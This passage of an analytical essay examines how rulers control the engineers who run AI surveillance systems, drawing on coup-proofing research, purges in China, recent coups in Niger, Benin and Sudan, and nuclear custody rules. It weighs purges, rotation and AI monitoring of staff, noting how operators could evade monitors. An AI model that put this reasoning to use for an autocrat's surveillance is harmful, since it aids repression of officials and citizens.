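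Xi has removed generals without relying on surprise. *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that six generals lost their seats in the national legislature in June. Li explains that these seats protect officers from arrest and prosecution, so losing one is a clear warning. Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation for seven months before they lost their posts on the state commission in August. That left only Xi and one other of its seven members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

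All these officers had time to react, and there was no coup. Sudduth's theory predicts this if the military was too weak to carry out a successful coup. But Sudduth points out that challenges to Chinese leaders usually go through the party rather than the army, so a coup was never very likely. The government describes the removals as a campaign against corruption, and some of the corruption is probably real.

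Purging has clearly left the army with less experience. Zhang Youxia and Liu were among its few commanders who had fought in a war, and Sudduth expects that developing younger officers who can replace them will take several years. In August, acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

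The damage to China's readiness to fight is less clear, because no war has tested it. Some of the damage may also predate the purge. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Removing the people responsible could eventually make the Rocket Force more capable.

Iraq offers better evidence that purging makes an army fight worse. Saddam routinely dismissed competent officers until he realized that losing to Iran could end his rule. He then began promoting officers on merit and encouraged his commanders to train and to talk to one another, and Sudduth says the army's performance improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988. It could improve that quickly because Iraq still had capable officers to promote.

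Armies are built to keep working after losing their commanders. They have deputies, manuals and a rank structure that determines who takes over. A small software team may have none of these, so a ruler could find an administrator harder to replace than a general.

### Dismissing an engineer

Sudduth assumes that a purge takes time to work, since soldiers may go on following a commander after the ruler has dismissed him. An engineer has no armed followers, and he can no longer do anything to the system once somebody cancels his accounts, which can take minutes. If Sharif could have ended Musharraf's authority over every soldier that quickly, the 1999 coup would probably have failed.

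However, the ruler can't cancel the engineer's accounts himself. He has to ask another AI operator, who may be the engineer's friend or expect to be dismissed next, and who may be the only person able to confirm that the accounts are closed. The engineer's colleagues also keep their own access after he has gone, and each of them now has a reason to worry. Even without staging a coup, they can make themselves harder to replace by no longer writing down what they know, or they can look for jobs abroad.

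Operators may also find out about a purge earlier than generals would, because they process intercepted calls and officials' travel records and are well placed to notice the security service's interest in them. A ruler who wanted to surprise his operators would have to plan the purge without using their systems.

The largest cost comes afterwards, when somebody has to learn the dismissed man's job. Suppose the ruler suspects an engineer and is planning for the next year. If he dismisses him, a loyal replacement needs m months to learn the system, and until then it works too badly to be of use in a crisis. If he keeps him, there is a probability r that the engineer will obstruct him when a crisis comes. If a crisis is equally likely in every month, dismissal is the smaller risk when

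r > m/12.

With a six-month gap, the ruler should keep the engineer unless he thinks obstruction is more likely than not. A ruler who plans further ahead should be quicker to dismiss the engineer, because the gap occurs only once. If he plans over three years, the probability of obstruction needed to justify dismissal falls from 50 to about 17 percent.

This calculation assumes that the ruler knows how long the gap will be, but he may not know whose knowledge matters. Suppose three of a system's 50 engineers each understand something that nobody else does. If the ruler dismisses ten engineers at random, he has about a 50 percent chance of losing at least one of those three. He could ask the team's managers who is essential, but they have an interest in naming themselves and their friends.

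Sudduth's argument about timing suggests that a ruler can most safely remove engineers he distrusts early in a system's life. He still has officials who can do the work by hand, so the engineers have little power. They also expect to gain power as he comes to depend on them, so they have reason to tolerate a limited purge now. But this is also when he knows least about which engineers are loyal and which are good at their jobs.

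### How AI tools could make purges cheaper

AI engineering tools could shorten the gap. Much of what a new administrator has to learn is already in the system's code, settings and records. An AI that can read these could explain them to him, or make routine repairs while he learns. If the gap fell from six months to one month, the threshold in the one-year example would fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent. It would then make sense for the ruler to dismiss people on fairly weak suspicion.

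AI tools will help less with knowledge that nobody recorded. An experienced administrator may know that one region's police always enter birth dates in the wrong column, or that a strange setting exists because a minister's son once set off an alert. The tools would also need wide access to the system, so the ruler would depend on whoever supplies and runs them. If dismissed engineers left false records, the AI would pass on the false information to the new staff.

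Making operators easier to replace might not make them more obedient. An operator who knows the ruler needs him can ignore a good deal of suspicion, but one who could lose his job next month has less to gain by waiting. In Sudduth's terms, officers have the most reason to strike when they expect to be weaker later, and a replaceable operator expects the same. Engineers have no troops, so it is more likely that some will leave, or help a rival while they still have something to offer.

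### Rotation

A ruler can rotate people regularly, before he suspects any of them. Sudduth argues that even officers who seem harmless can build a personal following if they stay in a key post for a long time. Rotation prevents this and is less alarming than a purge, because a transfer doesn't look like an accusation when everyone gets one.

Frequent rotation harms armies in a similar way to purging. Officers don't stay long enough to get to know their troops, or the other services they would have to work with in a war. If an engineer needs six months to learn a post, moving him every year means he spends half his time learning, compared with a sixth if he moves every three years.

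But rotation can help a technical team in a way it doesn't help a regiment, because each engineer who moves on leaves behind a system that at least two people understand. After a few rounds, the ruler is less likely to lose irreplaceable knowledge when he dismisses somebody, and a new administrator may notice something odd that his predecessor did. Rotation therefore makes later purges less damaging and less necessary.

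Rotation can also make an engineer more dangerous. After working on the cameras, the phone records and the police database, he knows how to harm all three and has met the people who run them. Goldring and Matthews think such acquaintances are part of what makes founding members dangerous. If nobody cancels his old access when he moves, he gradually gains more power than he would have had in one post. Rotation also requires a fairly large staff with similar skills. If only two people understand a component, the ruler can do little more than have them exchange posts.

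### Watching the staff with AI

A ruler who can't replace his operators might at least have AI watch them. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. This lets leaders find and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal. Nagawa regards this as a danger to democracy and wants new legal protection for officials. A dictator would welcome it, because he has usually had to rely on informants with interests of their own. Gunitsky gives the example of an AI that notices a change in an official's spending or meeting schedule.

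China has tried watching its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, probably because it worked too well, according to Gunitsky.

He may be right, but the number of officials it flagged doesn't show how many were guilty, and innocent officials would also have disliked the system. Either way, the people under surveillance had enough influence to get rid of it. A few dozen engineers have less political influence than China's local officials, but they could obstruct a monitoring system if they had any part in running it. Zero Trust was also designed to detect corruption, which leaves traces in property and company records, whereas an engineer who has secretly decided to let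 the cameras fail during the next uprising may leave no record until he does it.

Such threats are also rare, which makes them hard to predict. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 plotters, even the stricter threshold flagged about 20 innocent people for every plotter. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that better computers cannot remove this problem, because it comes from how rare the threat is.

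The same calculation gives a much better result for a ruler who is watching a small staff. Suppose one of his 150 operators is disloyal, and a monitor catches 99 percent of disloyal people and wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal ones. A single check will almost certainly flag the disloyal operator and, on average, one or two loyal ones, so about 40 percent of its alerts will be correct. If a replacement would need six months to learn the job, a 40 percent chance of disloyalty would still not justify dismissal in the one-year example above. If he would need only one month, it could be more than enough. A faster handover would therefore make a ruler more willing to dismiss flagged operators, including loyal ones.

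The real odds are worse than this for two reasons. If the monitor repeats the check every week and its errors are independent each time, it would wrongly flag loyal operators nearly 80 times a year. The 99 percent figure is also very generous, because a model learns from past cases and hardly any regime has a set of engineers known to have betrayed it. Administrators' normal work can also look suspicious, such as logging in at three in the morning or switching off an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

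People also adapt to surveillance, as Chinese internet users did when they wrote "river crab" to get past the censors. AI operators are better placed to do this than anyone else, because some of them may know exactly which signals the monitor uses. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that much of the power of surveillance comes from people's belief that they are always being watched, which makes them obey even when nobody is watching. Operators are harder to frighten this way because the people who maintain a surveillance system know what it misses.

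Monitoring may still be worth having because it can record what an engineer changed and when, even if it cannot detect his intentions. Those records would help the ruler find out afterwards who obstructed him. By raising the chance of catching obstruction, they would also let him deter it with a smaller salary, as in the earlier calculation on pay. Monitoring used this way can produce far fewer false alarms than trying to predict betrayal.

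### Who operates the monitor?

The monitor is an AI system, so it also needs AI operators, who can ignore an alert about a friend or fabricate one about a rival. Something similar seems to have happened in Henan province in 2022, when depositors wanted to protest after a banking scandal. Local officials reportedly stopped them from traveling by turning their health codes red, though the codes were meant to control Covid.

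A ruler who dismisses an AI operator over a false accusation could lose someone he needs for months, which is a more serious loss than that of a clerk in an ordinary bureaucracy. A plotter who controlled the monitor could therefore harm the ruler without touching the surveillance system, by getting him to dismiss his most loyal engineers.

Whoever runs a purge can also gain power from it. Zhang Shengmin, a general and former political commissar, led the campaign in China's military, and Xi has since promoted him to the Politburo, the party's leadership body, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026). Zhang is also the only general left on the Central Military Commission. Xi may have excellent reasons to trust him, but few other generals of his rank now remain who could oppose him.

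A ruler could put a relative in charge of the monitor, but the relative would have the same trouble understanding it as Saddam's son-in-law might have had with centrifuges. He could also buy the monitor from an outside company, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* warns that vendors tend to exaggerate how reliable their systems are.

A ruler with only 150 operators to watch might read the alerts himself, since each check would produce just two or three. He would see that an administrator had switched off an alarm at three in the morning, but he would have to ask another engineer whether that was sabotage or maintenance.

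## Does setting armed forces against each other prevent coups?

A ruler who selects, pays, purges or monitors people has to judge which of them are loyal. He needs less of this knowledge if he uses counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among forces that report to him separately. He can then survive a disloyal commander as long as another commander is willing to fight. Quinlivan thought such forces had helped protect Saddam Hussein and the Asads, but he studied only rulers who had lasted.

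Later researchers have compared many countries, including those whose rulers fell. The best evidence suggests that coups fail more often against rulers who counterbalance. It does not show that soldiers attempt fewer coups against them. Creating a new force may provoke an attempt.

### Counting rival forces

To compare countries, researchers need to measure how divided each country's armed forces are. In the early 2000s, Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer counted the separate ground forces in each country and compared the size of its paramilitary units with that of its regular army. The count alone is a weak measure because a presidential guard of 500 men adds as much to it as an army of 100,000.

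The effective number of forces corrects for size. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used it to study whether coup-proofing makes armies fight worse, which they argue it does. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of a country's ground troops that belong to each force, the effective number is

N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …).

N is 1 for a country with a single army and 2 for a country with two equal forces. If the army has 90 percent of the troops and a militia has the other 10 percent, N is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, because the militia hardly changes the balance.

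Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, applied this idea to coups between 1975 and 1999. They found that attempts became less likely as the armed forces approached two equally strong organizations, and more likely again beyond that point. They explain this by collective action and polarization. Each of two equal forces knows that only it can stop the other, while each of five may leave the fighting to the other four. They expected coups' chances of success to follow the same U-shaped curve, but the data did not support this.

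According to Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, Powell, by contrast, found no significant link between the effective number of forces and either coup attempts or their success. But he also found that countries with paramilitary forces had significantly fewer attempts, and that the attempts succeeded less often.

The measure may explain some of this disagreement. A palace guard of 2,000 men beside an army of 100,000 raises N only from 1 to about 1.04, although the guard may decide who holds the palace. A border police force as large as the army raises N to 2, even if its nearest post is 600 kilometers from the capital. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin says that a force must report to the regime independently of the military chain of command and have access to the places plotters would try to seize, but the effective number measures neither condition.

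### What De Bruin found

De Bruin therefore built her own dataset. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and memoirs by coup participants, to record who supervised each security force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed. This let her identify the forces that could realistically have stopped the army. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power anyway, whom many earlier studies had left out.

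De Bruin published her main results in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), an article that came out two years before her book. She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, but that rulers who counterbalance do not face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt go up in the year after a ruler creates a new security force.

This is almost the reverse of what Böhmelt and Pilster found, since their curve appeared in attempts and not in outcomes. Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg, wanted De Bruin to compare the old and new measures directly to see where they agree. After his own research with colleagues, he doubted that counterbalancing does much to prevent coups, which fits her result on attempts. Her result on success has less support from other studies, so confidence in it depends more on whether her measure is the better one. It probably is for this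 purpose, because it accounts for where a force is and whom it obeys.

De Bruin also considered whether the army's strength could explain her results. A weak army might be both bad at staging coups and easy for a ruler to divide, so counterbalancing could appear to stop coups that actually failed because the army was weak. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that she found only weak correlations between military strength and coup success, and between military strength and counterbalancing. Military strength would have to be related to both coup success and counterbalancing to create a false link between them, so it is unlikely to explain her results.

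A ruler cares about his overall chance of being overthrown, which is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and that half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2 percent. A parallel force that cuts the success rate to 30 percent lowers this risk to 1.2 percent. But if creating the force doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, his risk that year rises to 8 percent × 0.3, or 2.4 percent, and he becomes safer only later. Counterbalancing is then a poor response to a plot he expects within months, even if it would make him safer over a decade.

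The danger also seems to depend on the kind of force. De Bruin found that new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk.

She followed four rulers to see why. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali built a popular militia and Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana built a presidential guard, and soldiers overthrew both. One plausible reason is that officers can see police as doing a different job from theirs but see a militia as a replacement for the army. Ghana fits this explanation, because a guard with its own infantry also competes with the army for weapons and prestige. Ghana fits the statistics less well, because new guards in general did not significantly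 raise the risk of a coup. However, the data include few new forces of each type, so there may have been too few guards to detect an effect.

### Why a parallel force fights back

Counterbalancing might protect a ruler by stopping plotters from organizing, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters once a coup has begun.

Earlier work emphasized the difficulty of organizing a coup. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* started from the expectation that divided forces put "substantial coordination obstacles" in the way of plotters. Commanders in a unified army meet all the time, so another meeting doesn't look suspicious, but the heads of the army and the palace guard rarely have a reason to meet. If plotters can't reach an agreement with the other forces in advance, they may have to announce the coup and hope that those forces join. Parallel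 forces can also watch the army for unusual movements and report them directly to the ruler.

De Bruin thinks a force's reason to fight matters more. Over time, a guard or militia develops interests separate from the army's, and its members have cause to fear a military government. The new rulers might disband or demote the force, because the ruler they overthrew could use it to return to power. They can promise during the coup to leave it alone, but they would have good reasons to break that promise afterwards.

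A simple comparison shows how much this fear could matter. A commander's present post is worth 100 to him. If he stands aside, the coup succeeds, and his post under the new ruler is worth v. If he resists, he defeats the coup with probability q and keeps his post, and otherwise he loses everything. He resists when

100q > v.

A guard commander who expects the plotters to disband his unit might put v at 10, so he fights if he has better than a one in ten chance of winning. An army colonel who expects to keep much the same job under the new government might put v at 90, so he fights only if his chance is better than nine in ten. This could explain why soldiers in the plotters' own army so often wait to see what happens, while a small guard resists even when it is likely to lose.

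De Bruin compared the two explanations in sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded, including attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II of Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. The threat of resistance was a much more prominent cause of failure than difficulty in coordinating. If divided forces mainly stopped plotters from organizing, rulers who had them should also face fewer attempts, but her statistics show that they do not.

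However, case studies of coup attempts are a poor way to detect barriers to coordination. If a plot collapses because the army's commander doesn't dare approach the guard's commander, it never becomes an attempt, so it cannot be among the sixteen cases. The statistics would reveal the effect of such barriers only if nothing else raised the number of attempts, and De Bruin believes that resentment of the favored force raises it. Counterbalancing might prevent some attempts by keeping officers apart and provoke about as many by angering them, leaving the total unchanged.

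The threat of resistance ought to deter attempts too, since plotters can predict that a guard will fight them. Perhaps many plotters hope to win over the guard during the coup, or to convince it that everyone else has already joined. Singh argues that coups depend on that kind of persuasion. A parallel force would then make persuasion harder without making it look hopeless in advance.

### When the guards lead the coup

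A parallel force must be near the ruler to protect him, which also puts it in the best position to arrest him. In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president of Niger, the presidential guard stopped soldiers who tried to seize power. In July 2023 the same guard, still under General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained Bazoum in his residence, which stood inside the guard's base. Tchiani had led the guard since 2011, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023).

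Bazoum seems to have provoked the coup by trying to strengthen his position. He had been sidelining senior people in the army and the administration, and Tchiani feared he was next, according to Aksar, Lewis and Gauthier-Villars, who interviewed 15 Nigerien and Western officials and other informed people for Reuters. They also report that Tchiani was confident the other commanders would eventually go along with him. Purging a guard commander is therefore dangerous. Sudduth would advise rulers to wait until the commander is too weak to win a coup, but one who controls access to the ruler's residence may never be that weak.

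The other forces could still have resisted. According to McCullough and Sandor (2024), in *Briefing*, only about 350 guardsmen took part in the original blockade, which at first looked like a mutiny. That night, commanders from across the security forces appeared on television to announce a coup instead of ending the blockade.

McCullough and Sandor think that neither personal patronage nor the theory of coups as coordination games adequately explains how soldiers responded to the coup in Niger. The coup's leaders presented it as a way to correct the government's failing campaign against jihadists and to restore Niger's sovereignty by sending French troops home. Soldiers found this message so appealing that they assumed everyone else would support the coup, which made them less likely to resist it. That last step is close to Singh's theory, but McCullough and Sandor add that the content of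 the message matters too, and that a broadcast with a less appealing purpose might not have worked.

A month later, on 30 August 2023, the commander of Gabon's Republican Guard, General Brice Oligui Nguema, also removed his president, Ali Bongo, just after officials declared that Bongo had won another term. Bongo had survived an attempt in January 2019 led by a lieutenant, Kelly Ondo Obiang. Jin credits forces that the interior minister normally commanded, including the National Gendarmerie, with a crucial part in defeating that attempt, but nobody stopped the guard in 2023.

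De Bruin's account of why guards resist coups may help explain why these two armies did not. A guard fears a coup by the army because a military government could abolish it. An army has less to fear from a coup by the guard, since the guard's commander would still need an army after taking power. In the comparison above, the army's v is high whoever wins. If that is right, a small guard can check a large army better than the army can check the guard. This is an inference from two cases, and other things also differed. Niger's army command said at the time that it wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces, and Bongo's family had ruled for more than half a century and had few defenders left.

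Guinea-Bissau may be a third case. The officers who took power there in November 2025 said they represented every branch of the army, but most belonged to the presidential guard, according to Agenzia Fides' *Military coup on the eve of the announcement of the presidential election*. DW reports that General Horta N'Tam, whom they named interim leader, had been chief of staff of President Umaro Sissoco Embaló's personal guard. Both Embaló and his main opponent had just claimed victory in an election, and the opposition suspected that the coup was staged. If Embaló arranged it to avoid losing office, the guard was still obeying him, and the case is not evidence against counterbalancing.

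### Guards that needed foreign help

Guards have also defended their rulers recently, though with help. In Benin, on 7 December 2025, mutinous soldiers attacked the residence of President Patrice Talon in Cotonou and announced on state television that they had removed him. The Republican Guard fought them so close to the residence that Talon reportedly saw the fighting, according to Ford (2025), in *Benin*.

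The plotters had also abducted the chiefs of staff of the army and the National Guard from the Togbin military base. Losing both men might have paralyzed two of the forces that could resist, but the army still surrounded the base. The two men eventually went free in Tchaourou, more than 350 kilometers from Cotonou. Nigeria sent aircraft and ground troops. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) reports that France provided intelligence and that loyalists regained control the same day.

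Accounts differ on where the coup's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, had served. Ford says he served in the president's protection detail, while ThePrint describes him as an artillery officer in the National Guard. If Ford is right, the coup was partly a fight among the president's own protectors and did not simply set a disloyal army against a loyal guard.

Tchiani had to rely on his old guard in Niger in August 2026. Soldiers took hostages at Air Base 101, next to the capital's airport, and others tried to enter the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a security source who said the guard pushed back the soldiers at the palace. State television went off the air for just over an hour.

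The air base was harder to recover. The mutineers there outnumbered the guardsmen who came to retake it, and control of the base was unclear until Russian troops intervened on the ground and from the air, according to analysts cited by Asadu (2026) in *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*. Russia's Africa Corps had only 200 to 300 people in the country. One of the analysts, Wassim Nasr, said that all-out repression is easier for a foreign force. Its soldiers have no friends or cousins on the other side and no career in the local army to protect.

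The governance expert Pape Ibrahima Kane believes the junta would have fallen without the Russians. Cascais and Barry (2026), in *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*, are more cautious. They think Russian help was probably decisive in ending the revolt quickly, but that the guard and other loyal forces were also heavily involved. In both Benin and Niger, a guard held the most important building long enough for stronger forces to arrive. A guard that could not win by itself can still be useful in this way, provided the ruler has an ally who will come. It is difficult to say how either coup would have ended without such an ally.

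The attempt in Niger also supports De Bruin's argument about resentment. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) describes Niger as having two armies, the presidential guard and everyone else. Since 2023 the guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units have lost men fighting jihadists in the southwest and along the borders. Most soldiers earn less than €150 a month. The Sahel expert Mamadou Mouth Bane thinks soldiers at the front feel forgotten and treated worse than the presidential units.

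But those soldiers had other reasons to rebel. In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou puts more weight on a war that was going badly and that junior officers had little influence over. In 2025 soldiers in the garrison at Termit mutinied over living conditions and missing supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Men who lacked ammunition might have rebelled even if the guard had been just as poorly supplied. Favoring the guard probably made them angrier, and it also gave them someone to blame.

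Niger's guard was an old institution by then, so the case suggests that the resentment can last well beyond the first year after a ruler creates a force, if the ruler keeps favoring one force while another takes the casualties. De Bruin's finding concerns only that first year.

### When a coup becomes a civil war

If one armed force resists another, the fighting may continue. De Bruin found that coup attempts do not usually lead to civil war, but are more likely to when the ruler has an armed parallel force. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its coup of 1965, which turned into a civil war.

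This risk comes from the same willingness to resist that makes coups fail. If a ruler's guard surrenders, he loses power, but the country may be calm by evening. If the guard fights and neither side can win quickly, the capital becomes a battlefield. Commanders know this and may decide not to resist, which can weaken the protection that counterbalancing offers. In 2023, commanders in Niger said they wanted to avoid bloodshed, which may have been an excuse, although the danger was real.

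Sudan is the worst recent example of a rival force failing to protect a ruler. In 2013 the dictator Omar al-Bashir turned militias that had fought for him in Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), an armed force outside the regular army, under the command of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army removed Bashir, and the RSF sided with the army instead of defending him. The rivalry Bashir had created between the two forces did not stop them from agreeing to remove him.

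The RSF survived the fall of the ruler who created it. In October 2021 Dagalo and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, carried out a second coup together, this time against the civilians they shared power with. They then disagreed over whether the RSF should merge into the army within two years, as the army wanted, or within ten, as the RSF wanted. Dagalo had good reason to delay, because without his own troops he could no longer make anyone keep their promises to him. The two forces began fighting in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and the war drove more than ten million people from their homes.

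Each side accused the other of attempting a coup, so it is debatable whether Sudan fits De Bruin's pattern of a coup attempt that escalates. Sudan does show that a parallel force can be hard to remove after the ruler who wanted it has gone. Bashir's successors inherited two armies, each strong enough to stop the other from winning, which is the arrangement with the lowest coup risk on Böhmelt and Pilster's curve. That balance may have discouraged each side from seizing power alone for a few years, but it also meant that neither could end the war quickly once it began.

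### Do frightened rulers distort the results?

Fear of a coup can distort these comparisons in either direction, as it does with military spending. Jin notes that scholars still disagree about whether rulers coup-proof mainly when the risk is high or when it is low.

In a hypothetical group of 200 countries, half are calm, with a 2 percent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half are tense, with a 10 percent chance. A parallel force halves the risk wherever a ruler builds one. Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to build one, so 80 of the tense countries have one and only 20 of the calm ones do. The average risk is then 4.2 percent in countries with parallel forces and 3.6 percent in those without. Comparing only these averages would make the forces appear to cause coup attempts, even though they halve the risk.

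If rulers build parallel forces when they feel safe, comparing countries with and without them overstates how well the forces prevent coups. For example, if 80 of the calm countries and 20 of the tense ones have parallel forces that do nothing, the average risk is 3.6 percent with a parallel force and 8.4 percent without, so the forces appear to cut the risk by more than half. Researchers can adjust for income, regime type and past coups, but they cannot fully observe how tense a country is, and the ruler often knows more about that than they do.

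De Bruin argues that creating new forces provokes coup attempts. The Strategy Bridge reports that she concedes her data cannot rule out another explanation, that rulers in danger are more likely both to create a new force and to face an attempt. Her finding that rulers who counterbalance face no fewer attempts overall has the same weakness. If those rulers were already at higher risk, counterbalancing could have deterred some attempts without the data showing it.

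Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators increase counterbalancing after a failed coup, when the army is less able to retaliate. This extends Sudduth's argument about purges to the creation of new forces. Kyzym's two examples are Sierra Leone and Turkey, where the government put the gendarmerie, a militarized police force, fully under the interior ministry after the failed coup of 2016.

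Kyzym used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Rulers with several forces are more likely to survive a coup in the first place, so comparing levels would mix up cause and effect. In an invented example, if dictators who survived a coup went from an average of 2.0 forces to 2.6, while other dictators went from 2.2 to 2.4 over the same years, the estimated effect of the failed coup would be 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 forces. The real effect was statistically significant but moderate. The method still assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without a coup. That assumption fails if the survivors were already dividing their armies faster and this provoked the coup.

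Kyzym's result makes De Bruin's finding about new forces harder to interpret. A failed coup leaves the ruler temporarily safe, but it also shows that his army contains people willing to overthrow him. If he responds by creating a militia and soldiers try again a year later, the militia may have angered them, or they may have been angry all along. Comparing rulers who created a new force after a failed coup with those who did not would help, though the second group may have had less to fear.

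Counterbalancing is also hard to separate from the other steps a worried ruler takes. Jin therefore combines several signs of coup-proofing into a single score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. The signs include the number of security forces, purges, civilian ministers in important posts and cuts in military spending, and a statistical model estimates the weight of each from the data. The score can indicate how well protected a regime is overall, but not which measure protects it. Jin also counts budget cuts as coup-proofing because they leave soldiers with fewer resources for a coup, whereas Powell found fewer attempts where spending per soldier was high.

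The finding that coups fail more often against divided forces is less exposed to these problems, because it compares attempts with other attempts. But dividing the forces may change the kind of attempts soldiers make. Suppose soldiers in a group of countries would normally make ten attempts, of which five succeed. New parallel forces anger other soldiers into making ten more, but these are badly planned and only two succeed. The success rate falls from 50 to 35 percent, even though the new forces have stopped nobody and seven rulers have fallen instead of five.

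De Bruin's case studies help answer this objection. Unlike a success rate, the memoirs and news reports they draw on can often show whether a coup failed because the plotters were incompetent or because a guard shot at them.

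## What happened when states divided control of decisive technical systems?

Most of the forces De Bruin compared fight with rifles and armored cars. AI operators are more like the specialists who store nuclear warheads, tap telephones or run military networks, because a few of them can withhold or misuse something their ruler cannot do without. States have also divided control among these specialists, but nobody has counted the results as De Bruin counted coups.

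A state can divide control of a technical system by splitting one job into parts. If one team holds the missiles and another holds the warheads, nobody can launch a nuclear weapon without both teams. This is joint authorization, a rule that an action needs the consent of several people or teams. A state can also do something closer to counterbalancing and give several teams the same job, so that the ruler can compare their reports or turn to one team if another fails him.

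### Who held the warheads

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, the scientists of Los Alamos handed the plutonium to the US Army, which gave them a receipt. According to a history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, later wanted to keep the weapons in peacetime, while the armed forces argued that they could not be ready for war without them. The Defense Department did not gain full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites for another 14 years. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 American bombs in 1953. By 1961 there were some 18,000, and the military controlled 90 percent of them.

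The Soviet security service, later called the KGB, certainly watched the people who had the first Soviet warheads, but it is less clear that it held the warheads itself. Its chief, Lavrenti Beria, ran the early program, and its generals took key management posts at research institutes and factories, according to Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007). Some Western accounts say that the service also kept the warheads away from the army. But according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), early weapons came in pieces that only specialized crews could assemble, and for about a decade the industry that made them also stored them, assembled them and delivered them to the troops.

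In either account, the bomber and missile units did not hold the warheads. In 1958 custody passed to a new branch of the defense ministry, the 12th Main Directorate. If an order to use the weapons had come, its men would have taken the warheads out of storage, driven them to an agreed point and fitted them to the missiles or loaded them onto aircraft. An air force commander who rebelled would therefore have had no nuclear weapons for his bombers.

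The Soviet Union gave up much of this protection when it wanted to launch faster. Once it began putting missiles into silos in the second half of the 1960s, the directorate's men installed the warheads in advance and transferred custody to the missile crews. Ships' crews had been taking custody of their nuclear weapons since the late 1950s. Custody is still separate for shorter-range weapons, where speed matters less. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) reports that the directorate's troops still store bombs for aircraft and keep custody of them at the airbase even after assembly.

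### Code locks and the two-person rule

As warheads moved closer to the units that would fire them, both superpowers relied more on locks and procedures. In 1960 members of the US Congress visited bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, so a soldier who steals the weapon still needs the help of whoever holds the code.

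The two-person rule applies the same idea to people. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its codes, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centers for America's Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another center.

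Soviet engineers studied how many people should take part in a decision to launch missiles, and aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime, the missiles could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a preliminary command. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. An American president can, because the two-person rule applies only to the officers who carry out the order.

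Operators can weaken rules that divide control when they find them inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

A ruler could require two AI operators to approve any change to his surveillance system, much as two officers in a missile silo must act together to launch. But the officers guard against a single act that both would recognize, while an administrator makes many small changes a day, and a second operator can check them only if he understands them. Requiring two approvals for every repair would also let either operator leave the system broken by refusing, just as one officer's refusal stops a launch that needs two.

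### The nuclear briefcase in August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev's control of Soviet nuclear weapons depended on a briefcase called the Cheget, which connected him to the command system. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff each had one too. General staff officers operated Gorbachev's briefcase and took orders only from him, while the KGB supplied his bodyguards and ran his telephones. Formally, no single organization controlled both the president and his briefcase.

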